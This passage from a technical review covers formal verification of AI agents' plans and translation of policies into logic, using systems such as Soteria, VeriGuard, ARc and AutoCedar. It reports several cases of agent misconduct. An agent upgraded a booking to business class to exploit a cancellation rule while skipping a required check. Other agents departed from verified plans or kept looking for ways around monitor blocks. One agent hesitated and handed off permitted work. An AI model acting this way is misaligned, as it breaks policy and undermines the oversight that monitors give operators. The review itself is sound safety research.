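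Each tool has a contract, with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its result. For example, the cancellation tool's postcondition guarantees that it returns a reservation with the status "cancelled". Soteria uses the contracts and the guards to work out a symbolic state for each point in the plan, a formula covering every combination of values possible there.

| Point in the plan | Symbolic state |
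|---|---|
| LOOKUP | the reservation ID is valid |
| CHECK_AGE | as above, and *reservation* meets the lookup tool's postcondition |
| CHECK_RULES | as above, and *hours* is the time since booking |
| DO_CANCEL | as at CHECK_RULES, and *hours* ≤ 24 |
| NOT_PERMITTED | as at CHECK_RULES, and *hours* > 24 |
| DONE | as at DO_CANCEL, and the reservation is cancelled |

When several paths lead to the same point, Soteria joins their formulas with "or", so it doesn't have to list the paths one by one. The solver may still need a very long time on a complicated formula.

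### Valid calls, no dead ends and no broken rules

Soteria first checks that every tool call is valid. Dafny has to prove that Σ ∧ *g* → *P*, where Σ is the symbolic state, *g* is the guard and *P* is the tool's precondition. The solver searches for values that make Σ and *g* true but *P* false. If there are none, no run of the plan can call the tool with invalid inputs at that point.

The plan must also never get stuck. Wherever it branches, at least one guard has to be true for any values that can occur there, written Σ → (*g*<sub>1</sub> ∨ … ∨ *g*<sub>*n*</sub>). In the cancellation plan, "*hours* ≤ 24" and "otherwise" cover every case. If the model had written "*hours* < 24" and "*hours* > 24", the check would fail, because neither guard would be true at exactly 24 hours. Soteria also rejects a plan if any of its intermediate states is unreachable, which usually means that the guards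 contain a mistake. Plans can't contain loops either, so an agent can't write "try again until B is healthy". Together these restrictions ensure that every run ends, as long as each tool call returns.

For the policy rules, Soteria adds bookkeeping that exists only in the proof. It numbers the actions and records the inputs and result of every call that a rule mentions. At each end of the plan, Dafny has to prove every rule from these records. The rule about flown flights reads roughly as follows:

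> Every cancellation comes after a flown check that concerned the same reservation and found no flown flights.

Unlike the two database formulas above, this rule compares the inputs and results of separate calls. At NOT_PERMITTED the records contain no cancellation, so the rule holds. At DONE they contain one cancellation and no flown check, so the required *f* does not exist. Dafny reports an error. Soteria then rejects the plan before any tool runs and tells the model which rule failed.

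The repaired plan has to call the flown check and continue towards the cancellation only if the check finds no flown flight. A plan that called the check but ignored the answer would cancel even if a flight had been flown.

Rules can also require that a value come from a particular tool, such as a refund amount that must come from a reservation lookup rather than being generated by the model. Soteria therefore records which tools contributed to each variable, but it doesn't distinguish between calls to the same tool. A plan that looked up two reservations and refunded one with the other's amount would pass this check.

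Long plans are harder for models to get right, so Soteria has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling or refunding. Each sub-plan has its own proof and contract, and a larger plan can use it like a tool. On airline tasks with the model GPT-5.4-mini, sub-plans reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8. The share of planning turns that produced a fully verified plan rose from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68.

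The proofs depend on accurate tool contracts. At run time, Soteria compares every result with the contract and stops if they don't match. But a result can fit the contract and still be wrong, for example because the airline's flight data are out of date. The solver can also run out of time. If a plan still fails after the last retry, Soteria runs the version that passed the most checks and relies on a runtime monitor to block violations.

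### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on three benchmarks. In 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, the agent talked to a simulated customer and changed bookings or orders in a database. The other 43 tasks came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks, and involved files, documents and the command line. The researchers used 98 formal rules across the three benchmarks. A language model drafted them from the written policies and people corrected them, which took a few hours per benchmark.

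One of the four baselines was an agent given the policy as text. Another, NeMo Guardrails, used a language model to judge each tool call. The other two, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, checked calls against formal rules at run time. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking any rule. The table shows the best baseline's success rate, followed by Soteria's.

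| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

On average Soteria succeeded 1.7 times as often as the best baseline. It had no rule violations, while every baseline had between 5 and 42 on each benchmark with each model. But success on Toolathlon was low throughout. Even with Opus, Soteria succeeded on only eight of the 43 tasks.

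On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as the agent without guardrails, because it wrote a new plan at every turn of the conversation. With Opus, an airline task cost $0.80 instead of $0.32. Planning took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model. Soteria was cheaper with all four models on Toolathlon tasks, which needed only one plan each. With Opus, a Toolathlon task cost $0.43 instead of $0.97.

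### When the agent departs from a verified plan

In this experiment, Soteria showed the agent its plan as a flowchart of the remaining steps and let the agent choose its tool calls. Before each call, the runtime monitor added the proposed call to the record of earlier ones and blocked the call if it would break a rule. To see what each part contributed, He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks.

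| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With plan verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With sub-plans as well | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the runtime monitor as well | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Plan verification removed only three violations for each model, and the monitor removed the rest. Bad plans can't explain most of the violations left after verification, at least for GPT-5.4-mini, which produced a fully verified plan in nearly every turn once it had sub-plans. The agent must often have departed from a correct plan, and a proof about a plan covers only the runs that follow it. In tests by Oota and colleagues, models also often failed to follow plans they had written themselves.

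Soteria has a strict mode that closes this gap by allowing only the calls that the plan permits at its current state. This mode can also block harmless calls. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, strict mode blocks the lookup unless the plan includes it. He et al. suggest strict mode for high-stakes work, but their results come from the more permissive flowchart mode.

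Plan verification can enforce rules about later steps, which a monitor can't check in advance. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria can reject a plan that lacks this step, and at the end of the task it checks that the agent actually read the file back.

### Proving the guard correct instead of the plan

To stop most violations, a monitor needs correct code of its own. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) applies formal proof to this code. A language model turns a safety request into a Python function that allows or denies an action, and writes formal constraints on what the function may return. The system clarifies ambiguities in the request, with the user if possible, and runs automatically generated tests. The program verifier Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets its constraints for all inputs that satisfy its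 preconditions. If the proof fails, the model revises the code.

For the database, such a function might take two inputs: whether a server carries traffic and whether a snapshot exists. It would be constrained to allow a deletion only if the server carries no traffic and a snapshot exists. The function would run before each deletion, whether or not the agent was following a plan, but it could not check whether the rest of the plan made sense.

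The proof also doesn't cover how the function gets its inputs. In Miculicich and colleagues' experiments, a language model extracted them from the agent's text. If this model wrongly listed A as having no traffic, the proven function would allow the deletion. A language model also writes the constraints, so a person has to confirm that they match the original request.

The researchers tested VeriGuard on simulated attacks, such as malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. With four models from 2025, it reduced the average attack success rate to zero. The formal proof made no measurable difference. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding the generated function cut the success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and further steps before the proof brought it to zero. The proof could still be useful because it is meant to cover inputs that no test includes, but this experiment gives no evidence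 of its value.

A language model that judged whether each action complied with the policy also stopped every attack. However, agents with this judge completed 40% to 68% of their tasks, depending on the model, compared with 57% to 85% for VeriGuard.

### Does safety cost completed tasks?

He and colleagues conclude that "safety and utility need not be traded off". Their airline and retail results support this. With all four models, Soteria completed more tasks without violations than the agent without guardrails completed, even counting the tasks in which that agent broke rules.

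Part of the explanation is that plans make hesitant agents act. On retail tasks that required a change to an order, Opus without guardrails made the expected change only 57% of the time. In one case it made 11 calls to look up the customer, order and products, then passed the customer to a human instead of exchanging the item. With a plan that named the next step, it always made a change when one was required. An unverified plan might give much of the same benefit. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the success rate was 34% without a plan and 44% with an unverified one. He and colleagues did not report a test of the monitor with unverified plans, so it is hard to tell how much the proofs contributed.

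How an agent responds to a block also affects whether it completes its task. When VeriGuard blocked a tool call without explanation, agents completed 45% of their tasks. When it also identified the broken rule and prompted them for a new plan, they completed 63%. No attack succeeded in either case. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of two smaller open-weight models in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they kept looking for ways around the blocks.

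The Toolathlon results don't fit the claim. Of the 43 tasks, Opus completed 13 without guardrails and eight with Soteria, while Haiku completed seven without guardrails and four with Soteria. These numbers are small, and the other two models completed at least as many tasks with Soteria as without guardrails. The agents without guardrails broke rules in most of the tasks they completed, but some of these rules are minor, such as the requirement to list a folder's contents before writing a file. A company might reasonably prefer more finished tasks to perfect compliance with such rules.

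Soteria's lead over the best baseline is also uncertain in at least one case. The main results come from a single attempt at each task. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria had three planning retries in this test instead of eight, which may have lowered its score. AgentSpec averaged 4.4 violations per run, while Soteria had none.

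The researchers counted zero violations using the same rules that the monitor used to block calls. They also corrected some rules and added others while examining the results. The zero therefore means only that the calls complied with 98 formulas, which may not capture everything in the airline's or the shop's policy.

In one airline task, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. GPT-5.4-mini, without guardrails, upgraded one of them to business class, apparently because the policy allows business-class cancellations, and then cancelled both. It never checked whether any of the flights had already been flown, yet the benchmark gave it full marks because the reservations ended up cancelled. Soteria's monitor would have required that check. But none of the 24 airline rules forbids the upgrade, so an agent that made the required checks and read the reservation again after upgrading it could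 still cancel this way and count as fully compliant.

Together, the results support the narrower claim that, on customer-service tasks, a plan that shows the agent what to do next can more than offset the task failures that blocking would otherwise cause.

### Short plans and early evidence

Checkers that examine every path have so far handled fairly short plans. Dantas and colleagues put the range at 5 to 30 actions, while agents that repair software or work on the open web may take from 50 to more than 500. The number of states can grow exponentially with plan length, and it grows further when several agents act at once. Sub-plans help because the verifier can rely on their contracts instead of examining every step again. In the experiment by He and colleagues, though, even the plans without sub-plans had a median of only 11 states.

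The evidence is also at an early stage. Dantas and colleagues graded nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine for rating how certain a body of evidence is. Two were rated "moderate". The other seven were rated "very low", which means the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. The claim that AgentProof can detect structural mistakes in under a second is among the seven, because it rests on a single study of 18 workflows.

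One person selected the review's studies, and a later repeat of the search found 11 relevant ones that the review had missed. The main search ended in May 2026 and did not include Soteria. Dantas and colleagues advise against static verification for agents that plan at run time because it needs a finite graph prepared in advance. Soteria meets this requirement by having the agent write the graph first and checking it before the agent acts. This works for a flight cancellation or a database failover, where an agent can foresee the possible results of each step. It is much less suited to an investigation in which each finding determines what to look at next.

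## Writing the rules and finding contradictions among them

A proof that a plan obeys the rules assumes that the rules express what people want and that the system model correctly describes what the actions do. Suppose that deleting a server also deletes the snapshots stored with it, but the system model leaves this out of its description of *delete*. The engineers' runbook for the failing database would pass every check described so far, yet running it would leave no snapshot. Mistakes in the rules can go unnoticed just as easily, because most rules start as a sentence in ordinary language that a person or an AI model has to translate into logic.

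### Two translations of one sentence

Take the sentence "never delete a server that is in use". Suppose the company also has a server C, which analysts use for reports and which continuously copies its data from A. Here are two possible translations, where *x* stands for any server:

1. **G** (delete *x* → no traffic goes to *x*)
2. **G** (delete *x* → no traffic goes to *x*, and no server copies data from *x*)

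Both are well formed, and a checker would accept either as a rule. But they permit different plans:

| Plan | Translation 1 | Translation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A before redirecting traffic | rejected | rejected |
| The engineers' runbook | permitted | rejected, because C still copies from A |
| The runbook, with C switched to copy from B before the deletion | permitted | permitted |

Under the first translation, a plan can pass even if it stops the analysts' reports from updating. The second translation is stronger, meaning that the first permits every plan the second does. But the second isn't necessarily better, because it blocks a harmless deletion if C is a forgotten test server. The sentence doesn't determine which translation is right, and it leaves other questions open, such as whether a server is in use if a job will run on it tonight.

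Acar and Goldweber (2026) point out in *Safe Autoformalization* that whether it is safer for a formula to be too strong or too weak depends on its purpose. A rule that a checker enforces should be at least as strong as the intended one, so that nothing forbidden gets through. An assumption, such as the effect of an action in the system model, should be no stronger than what is true.

### How often models translate correctly

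*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often language models correctly translate a planning problem's starting state and goal from English into PDDL. The researchers' program turned the model's version and a reference version into graphs, added any goal facts that the problem implied but did not state, and checked whether the objects could be matched so that the two graphs were identical. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were syntactically valid and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. For most of the translations, a planning program could therefore return a valid plan for the wrong task.

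Newer models do much better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) ran about 60 Planetarium problems through a pipeline that let each model try to repair its translation up to twice.

| Model | Correct at first attempt | Correct after repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7% | 100% |

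The Planetarium problems involve only simple tasks, such as stacking blocks, and their descriptions are close to the formal versions. Rosa and colleagues also tried problems with numbers and durations. On these, 98% of GPT-5.5's final translations passed all the automatic checks, but only 7% matched the reference. The comparison with the reference counts a different but equally correct way of writing a problem as a failure, so the true share of correct translations could be much higher. The experiment doesn't show how much higher.

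Informal language seems to be less of an obstacle than one might expect. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026), employees of a game-testing company, most with no experience of PDDL, wrote 90 goals in their own words. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of them correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the available facts and objects, and the models should have explained why. Instead, each model wrote a formal goal for two to four of these 45. Such a mistake is hard to notice because the planner receives a well-formed goal that differs from what the user asked for.

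### Choosing the safer translation

One precaution is to ask a model for several translations of a rule and use the most common one. Acar and Goldweber, who work at AWS, found that this can select a rule that is too weak. In one of their examples, the written rule requires every method, or type of request, in API Gateway to have logging enabled. API Gateway is a service that passes requests to applications. Of ten translations, four meant "if there are any methods, they all have logging", and three meant "there is at least one method, and they all have logging". These differ only for a configuration with no methods. AWS treats that case as a violation, so the most common translation was wrong.

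Their own method first uses a solver to sort the translations by strength. Starting with the strongest, it considers each step to a weaker one by having a language model judge whether the additional situations the weaker version allows still comply with the original sentence. The method takes the step only if the model answers yes in most of several attempts. The rule ends up stricter than necessary if a step is wrongly rejected, and it can let violations through if one is wrongly accepted. In the API Gateway example, the additional situation was "no methods", and the search stopped at the stronger rule.

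Acar and Goldweber tried this on 64 AWS rules, using Claude Opus 4.6 both to write the translations and to judge them. For 44 rules, all the translations were equivalent. For the other 20, they deployed test configurations to find out what each rule permits. The most common translation was too weak in five cases. Their method never chose one that was too weak, but it twice chose one that was stricter than necessary. When the same model judged each translation as a whole, without the ordering, the result was too weak in five cases, and in six more the model rejected every translation.

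In a larger test with 152 rules, the method chose at least three that were too weak. There may have been more, because the researchers inspected only the cases a language model had flagged. The method still depends on a model's judgement about meaning, and Acar and Goldweber acknowledge that "no proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence".

### Translating a whole policy

Company policies contain many rules that refer to one another. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes an Amazon service, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), that tests a chatbot's answers against a written policy. It checks individual claims, such as "this customer is eligible for a refund", rather than sequences of actions. An agent could use the same kind of check before issuing the refund.

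ARc translates the policy in advance. It splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers. If the model writes something invalid, ARc sends it back to the model with the error. ARc then combines the passages and merges variables that appear to mean the same thing. Warnings about unused variables and contradictory rules help people review the result. Reviewers can also examine solver-generated test cases and read each rule in English. The English comes from fixed templates, so no language model can distort it.

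When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into a premise *P* and a conclusion *C*. For "since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", the premise is that the visitor has at least $50 and the conclusion is that entry is allowed. A solver compares the translations, and by default ARc continues only if all three agree in meaning. It then tests the claim against the policy *M*:

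| Verdict | What the solver proved |
|---|---|
| Impossible | *M* rules out *P* |
| Invalid | *M* and *P* together rule out *C* |
| Valid | *C* follows from *M* and *P* |
| Satisfiable | *C* may be true or false |

In one example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly says no. Without credits, a 40% senior discount reduces the $37.50 low-season fee to $22.50, and a $10 processing charge and 10% tax bring the total to $35.75. But the policy also lets visitors buy credits at a reduced price and use them for part of the fee. Using credits lowers the senior discount to 25%, yet the total comes to only $35.34. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer correct.

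An and colleagues report that ARc is more than 99% sound. They define soundness as 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions), which is a measured rate, not a logical guarantee. They tested ARc three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs, using policies that nobody had reviewed by hand. Recall is the share of correct answers that a method approved.

| Method | Soundness | Recall | Wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions |
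|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 |
| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 27 |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 30 |

The researchers chose to measure soundness this way because service operators want to know how often a request leads to a wrong approval. A checker that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure. For an agent that acts on every approval, the share of approvals that are wrong matters more. ARc approved 179 answers, of which 10 were wrong, or about one in 18.

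Human review helped in a small test on an airline's refund policy. Before the review, ARc approved 13 answers, two of them wrongly. After people spent several hours correcting the rules, it approved 20, all correctly, and recall rose from 25% to 45.5%. The reviewers also had to settle questions the policy left open, such as whether passengers can claim a refund for a five-hour delay if they eventually took the flight. About two thirds of the test cases had already been used during the review, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new questions.

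### Letting the user confirm a formal statement

Only the person who made a request can resolve some of its ambiguities. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu et al., 2025) gives an example from Ansible, a tool for configuring remote machines from a central one. A request to copy a file from one path to another could mean copying it within the remote machine, from the central machine to the remote one, or from the remote machine to the central one. The researchers meant the first, but all six language models they tried wrote code for the second.

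Their system, Astrogator, adds a formal statement that the user can read and confirm before the system checks any code. For copying certain files to the central machine, which Ansible calls the controller, the statement is:

```
copy files with glob="*.war" from remote /tmp to controller /backup
```

The statement leaves out details that a user might not know. For example, it can refer to the software package "numpy", and a knowledge base supplies the name that each operating system uses for it. Astrogator then works out how the statement and the generated code would each change the machine's state, using symbols for unknown values. Astrogator accepts the code if the code makes the required changes. It also lists anything else the code does or assumes, such as the existence of a certain user account, so that the user can decide whether it is acceptable.

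Councilman and colleagues tested Astrogator on 1,260 programs that language models had written for 21 tasks. Tests on virtual machines showed that 334 were correct. Astrogator accepted 83% of the correct programs and rejected 92% of the incorrect ones. Because most of the programs were incorrect, a fifth of those it accepted were wrong.

Of the 70 incorrect programs that Astrogator accepted, 49 were for the task of copying a file within the remote machine. The generated code took the file from the central machine instead, which gives the right result only if both machines have the same file. Astrogator reports this assumption, but nobody read the reports in the experiment. The researchers also wrote all the formal statements, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would notice a wrong one.

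People often misjudge rules they read in their original form. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) describes a user study in which participants reviewed changes to access policies, which determine who may do what in a system. On the hardest part of the task, accuracy was 39% without help and 93% with a tool that summarised the requests a policy allows.

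Rules are also easier to review in small pieces. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates requirements into Cedar, a language for access policies. A reviewer, who may be a person or another language model, approves one short condition at a time, shown next to the sentence it came from. The system uses the approved conditions to calculate which requests the final policy must allow and which it must deny. A language model then writes the policy, and a solver checks it against these limits. In 200 test cases, 89% of the resulting policies were equivalent to independently prepared ones, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

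### Finding the rules that conflict

The review of the airline's refund policy also found a contradiction. An early passage denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later one grants refunds to passengers whom the airline refused to board. ARc had translated both as rules without exceptions. For a test question about a passenger refused boarding on a flight that operated, the solver returned "impossible" and listed the two conflicting rules.

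A solver that checked only whether the two rules could both be true would have found no problem, because both hold as long as the airline never turns anyone away. Many conflicts between rules appear only in particular situations, so a useful check has to include situations as well as rules.

Suppose a company has these two rules:

- Delete failed servers within 24 hours.
- Never delete the only copy of customer data.

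Normally a company can follow both by copying the data first. But suppose A has failed, holds the only copy of some customer data, and has a disk that will remain unreadable for the next 24 hours. In SMT-LIB, `=>` means "if … then", and each constraint can have a name:

```
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
(declare-const failed Bool)      ; A has failed
(declare-const deleted Bool)     ; A is deleted within 24 hours
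(declare-const other-copy Bool)  ; another copy exists by then
(declare-const readable Bool)    ; A's disk is readable in time
(declare-const has-owner Bool)   ; A has a named owner

(assert (! (=> failed deleted)      :named delete-within-24h))
(assert (! (=> deleted other-copy)  :named keep-last-copy))
(assert (! (=> other-copy readable) :named copying-needs-disk))
(assert (! failed                   :named a-has-failed))
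(assert (! (not readable)           :named disk-unreadable))
(assert (! has-owner                :named servers-have-owners))
(check-sat)
(get-unsat-core)
```

The solver returns `unsat`, which means that the constraints cannot all be true. A has failed, so someone must delete it. Deleting it requires another copy, and making one requires a readable disk, which A doesn't have.

The last command asks for an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that cannot all be true together. The first core a solver returns may include constraints that have nothing to do with the conflict. To remove them, a program can leave out one constraint at a time and run the solver again. If the remaining constraints can now all be true, the program puts the constraint back because it was needed. Otherwise, the program drops it.

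| Constraint left out | Can the others all be true? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| delete-within-24h | yes, if A stays | keep |
| keep-last-copy | yes, if A is deleted and the data are lost | keep |
| copying-needs-disk | yes, if a copy comes from somewhere else | keep |
| a-has-failed | yes, if A stays | keep |
| disk-unreadable | yes, if someone copies the data and then deletes A | keep |
| servers-have-owners | no | drop |

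The smallest conflicting subset is therefore the first five constraints. A real policy might contain hundreds of rules, and this procedure would still reduce them to the few that people need to discuss. If there are several separate conflicts, the procedure finds one at a time, and not always the smallest.

The core also shows the possible ways to resolve the conflict. The company could extend the deadline, accept the loss of the data or pay a specialist to recover the disk. The solver has no basis for choosing among these. Changing the plan won't help, although it often does when two steps undo each other. An agent that waits breaks neither rule until the deadline passes, so the conflict might go unnoticed for a day unless someone looks for it in advance.

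### Contradictory assumptions

A contradiction among the assumptions is more dangerous than one among the rules. To prove that a plan is safe, a solver searches for a case in which all the assumptions are true and the plan breaks a rule. If the assumptions contradict each other, they can't all be true, so the search finds nothing and the checker approves the plan.

Suppose a system model takes its facts from two inventories. One lists A as carrying traffic, while the other is out of date and lists A as idle. A checker that accepts both facts would approve a plan that deletes A before redirecting the traffic. From "A is carrying traffic", it can infer "A is carrying traffic or the plan is safe". But the other inventory lists A as idle, which contradicts the first half of that statement, so the checker concludes that the plan is safe. The same argument would prove that the plan is unsafe, or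 any other statement.

Acar and Goldweber note that an impossible condition rejects every plan when used as a rule, which people soon notice, but lets every proof succeed when used as an assumption, which may look like a good result.

Several tests can catch this problem:

- Ask the solver for one state in which all the assumptions are true. If there is none, an unsatisfiable core shows which ones conflict.
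- Give the checker some plans that are known to be bad, and make sure it rejects them.
- For each rule of the form "if … then", find a run of the plan in which the "if" part happens. The rule "if the plan promotes B, traffic must later reach B" is true of any plan that never promotes B, so a pass may mean very little.

ARc has a similar safeguard: it tests whether the policy rules out the premise before testing whether the conclusion follows. Without this check, it would have approved any answer about the passenger who was refused boarding, including "no refund". None of these tests can show that the assumptions are true. If both inventories are out of date in the same way, the tests will find no contradiction between them.

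### Competing goals and priorities

Networks often have separate control programs for different goals, such as directing traffic and saving energy. Zhang and colleagues report that people still play a central part in reconciling competing goals. Suppose traffic between two sites reaches 60 gigabits per second, and each link between them can carry 40 gigabits per second and uses 90 watts. One goal is to carry all the traffic even if any one link fails. This requires 40(*n* − 1) ≥ 60, where *n* is the number of active links, so at least three links must be active. This conflicts with a second goal, a power limit of 200 watts, which requires 90*n* ≤ 200 and so allows at most two.

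Each goal is reasonable, and each control program could meet its own, but together the programs might switch the third link on and off all day. A solver given both goals and the traffic level finds the contradiction immediately. At night, when traffic falls to 40 gigabits per second, two links satisfy both goals.

A goal such as "use as little power as possible" never contradicts another rule, because it sets no limit. Some solvers can treat some rules as mandatory and others as weighted preferences, then find the best option that meets all the mandatory ones. If the power limit were a preference, the network would keep three links on during the day. Someone still has to decide which rules are mandatory and how much weight each preference gets.

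Priorities among rules settle conflicts in advance. Cedar allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it, so a prohibition always overrides a permission. This works well for permissions. If one rule lets an agent delete failed servers and another forbids deleting the last copy of customer data, the agent can't delete a failed server that holds the last copy, and leaving it in place breaks neither rule.

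But "delete failed servers within 24 hours" is a duty, and blocking the deletion leaves it unfulfilled. The company needs an explicit exception, such as "unless the server holds the only copy of customer data, in which case alert its owner". Exceptions are easy to miss when translating a policy if they appear far from the rule they modify, as they did in the airline's policy.

Priorities can also hide mistakes. A prohibition that is accidentally too broad silently overrides every permission it conflicts with. AutoCedar therefore sends a conflict between two requirements back to the reviewer instead of automatically applying the prohibition.

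### Rules that nobody wrote

No consistency check can reveal a missing rule. An empty list of rules is perfectly consistent, and every plan complies with it.

One task was to restart a machine if it needed a restart. Astrogator wrongly accepted three generated programs that restarted it every time. The formal statement required a restart when one was needed but did not rule out restarts at other times. Most people wouldn't think to write down that restriction because they would take it for granted.

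Sometimes the system model lacks facts that a rule needs. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues describe a musician who wants to let her band download her new album. If the model records only that a user has the role "band member", the rule lets members of any band download it. The correct rule requires a record of which band made the album and who belongs to that band. No later check can detect the mistake, because the rule looks right within the simpler model. When AutoCedar built its own models from three sets of written requirements, those models lacked the vocabulary to express 46 of 316 test requests.

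Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in making agents safe, and support this with translation results like those from Planetarium in 2024. Those results are now out of date, but better translation doesn't supply rules missing from the text. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), for example, describes a system that turns an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar rules. If none of those sources mentions snapshots, the rules probably won't either.

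People can make omissions less likely or less harmful. AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to say whether each list of permitted cases is complete. If it is, the final policy must deny everything else. A forgotten permission then leads to a blocked request, which someone will probably report. This doesn't help when a permission is too broad or the missing rule is a duty, such as taking a snapshot first. To catch these problems, an organisation can use a solver to generate situations that the current rules allow, then ask experienced operators whether any look wrong. It can also check that the rules would have stopped each past incident, such as GitHub's.

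## Asking a language model to check the plan

A language model can find problems in a plan that breaks no written rule. Its training data include many runbooks and incident reports, so it may flag a plan for the failing database that lacks a snapshot, even if no rule requires one. It can also check the agent's interpretation of the request, for example whether "keep the service up" permits deleting the failing server.

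The simplest arrangement is self-critique, in which the model that wrote the plan also reviews it. A second model can review the plan instead. It can use information the planner lacked, such as the full company policy, and if the planner misread the request, the second model might not make the same mistake. A model can also translate the plan into a formal language for a conventional program to check. While translating, it can add common-sense preconditions that nobody wrote down, such as that a glass must be upright before someone fills it.

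None of these arrangements gives a guarantee. A reviewing model can be wrong about a particular plan even if it is accurate on average. When a model translates the plan for a checker, the checker's proof applies only to the translation, which may not match the plan.

### The case for external checkers

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that models should propose plans and external checkers should verify them. In their design, several checkers examine each proposal, and a controller combines their objections into the next prompt. Conventional programs such as VAL check hard requirements, including preconditions, timing and budgets, and every one of these programs must accept the plan. Language models may comment on softer requirements like style and the user's preferences. They can also help experts write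 the system model, as long as the experts check the result. If the hard checkers are sound, they reject every bad proposal, though generating and checking those proposals still takes time.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a language model that plans badly won't necessarily check plans well. Checking a plan takes far less computation than finding one, but they argue that this difference helps only a program that actually works through the problem. If a model mostly recalls text that resembles the answer, an easier problem gives it no advantage.

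Their early experiments with GPT-4 supported this view. In one, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that connected points had different colours. It was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Self-critique lowered its score, because GPT-4 failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. In planning problems where VAL checked GPT-4's plans, the success rate reached 82% on block-stacking within 15 rounds of feedback and 70% on package deliveries. It reached only about 10% on block-stacking problems with disguised names, because GPT-4 rarely proposed good plans, even though VAL could reject the bad ones.

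The tests by Corrêa and colleagues show that it is out of date to claim language models can't plan. The argument for external checkers holds up better, because a high success rate doesn't guarantee that any particular plan is correct. Its main weakness is that somebody has to supply an accurate model of the system, and many tasks don't have one.

### When self-critique works

The best evidence for self-critique comes from *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). The researchers gave a model the formal description of every action and had it check its own plan. At each step, the model looked up the preconditions, checked them and wrote down the resulting state. If it found a mistake, it wrote a new plan with the failed ones in its context, up to ten times. VAL graded the final plans. For comparison, the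 researchers also ran a version with VAL as the critic. The table shows the percentage of problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro solved.

| Problems | No critique | Self-critique | VAL as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| The same, with disguised names | 22.3 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Stacking 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Delivering packages | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Crossing rooms with locked doors, hard version | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |

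In the first two rows, the model took a majority vote among five critiques. In earlier work with GPT-4, self-critique raised the success rate on problems with 3–5 blocks from 40% to only 55%, compared with 87% for a perfect checker.

Further tests on problems with 3–7 blocks show where the improvement came from. With the full instructions, the model solved 79.5% of the problems. Removing the action descriptions from the critique prompt lowered this to 74.4%, and also removing the three-part procedure for each step lowered it to 64.0%. With a prompt that asked only for a careful evaluation with written reasoning, the model solved 57.5%, hardly more than the roughly 56% it solved without any critique. Self-critique worked when the model carried out a validator's algorithm itself, step by step. An organisation that has formal descriptions of its actions can run a real validator, which takes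 less compute and applies the algorithm without slips.

The model very rarely rejected a correct plan. Its most common remaining error was to accept a wrong one, which is more dangerous. These models were from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer such errors.

### A second model as judge

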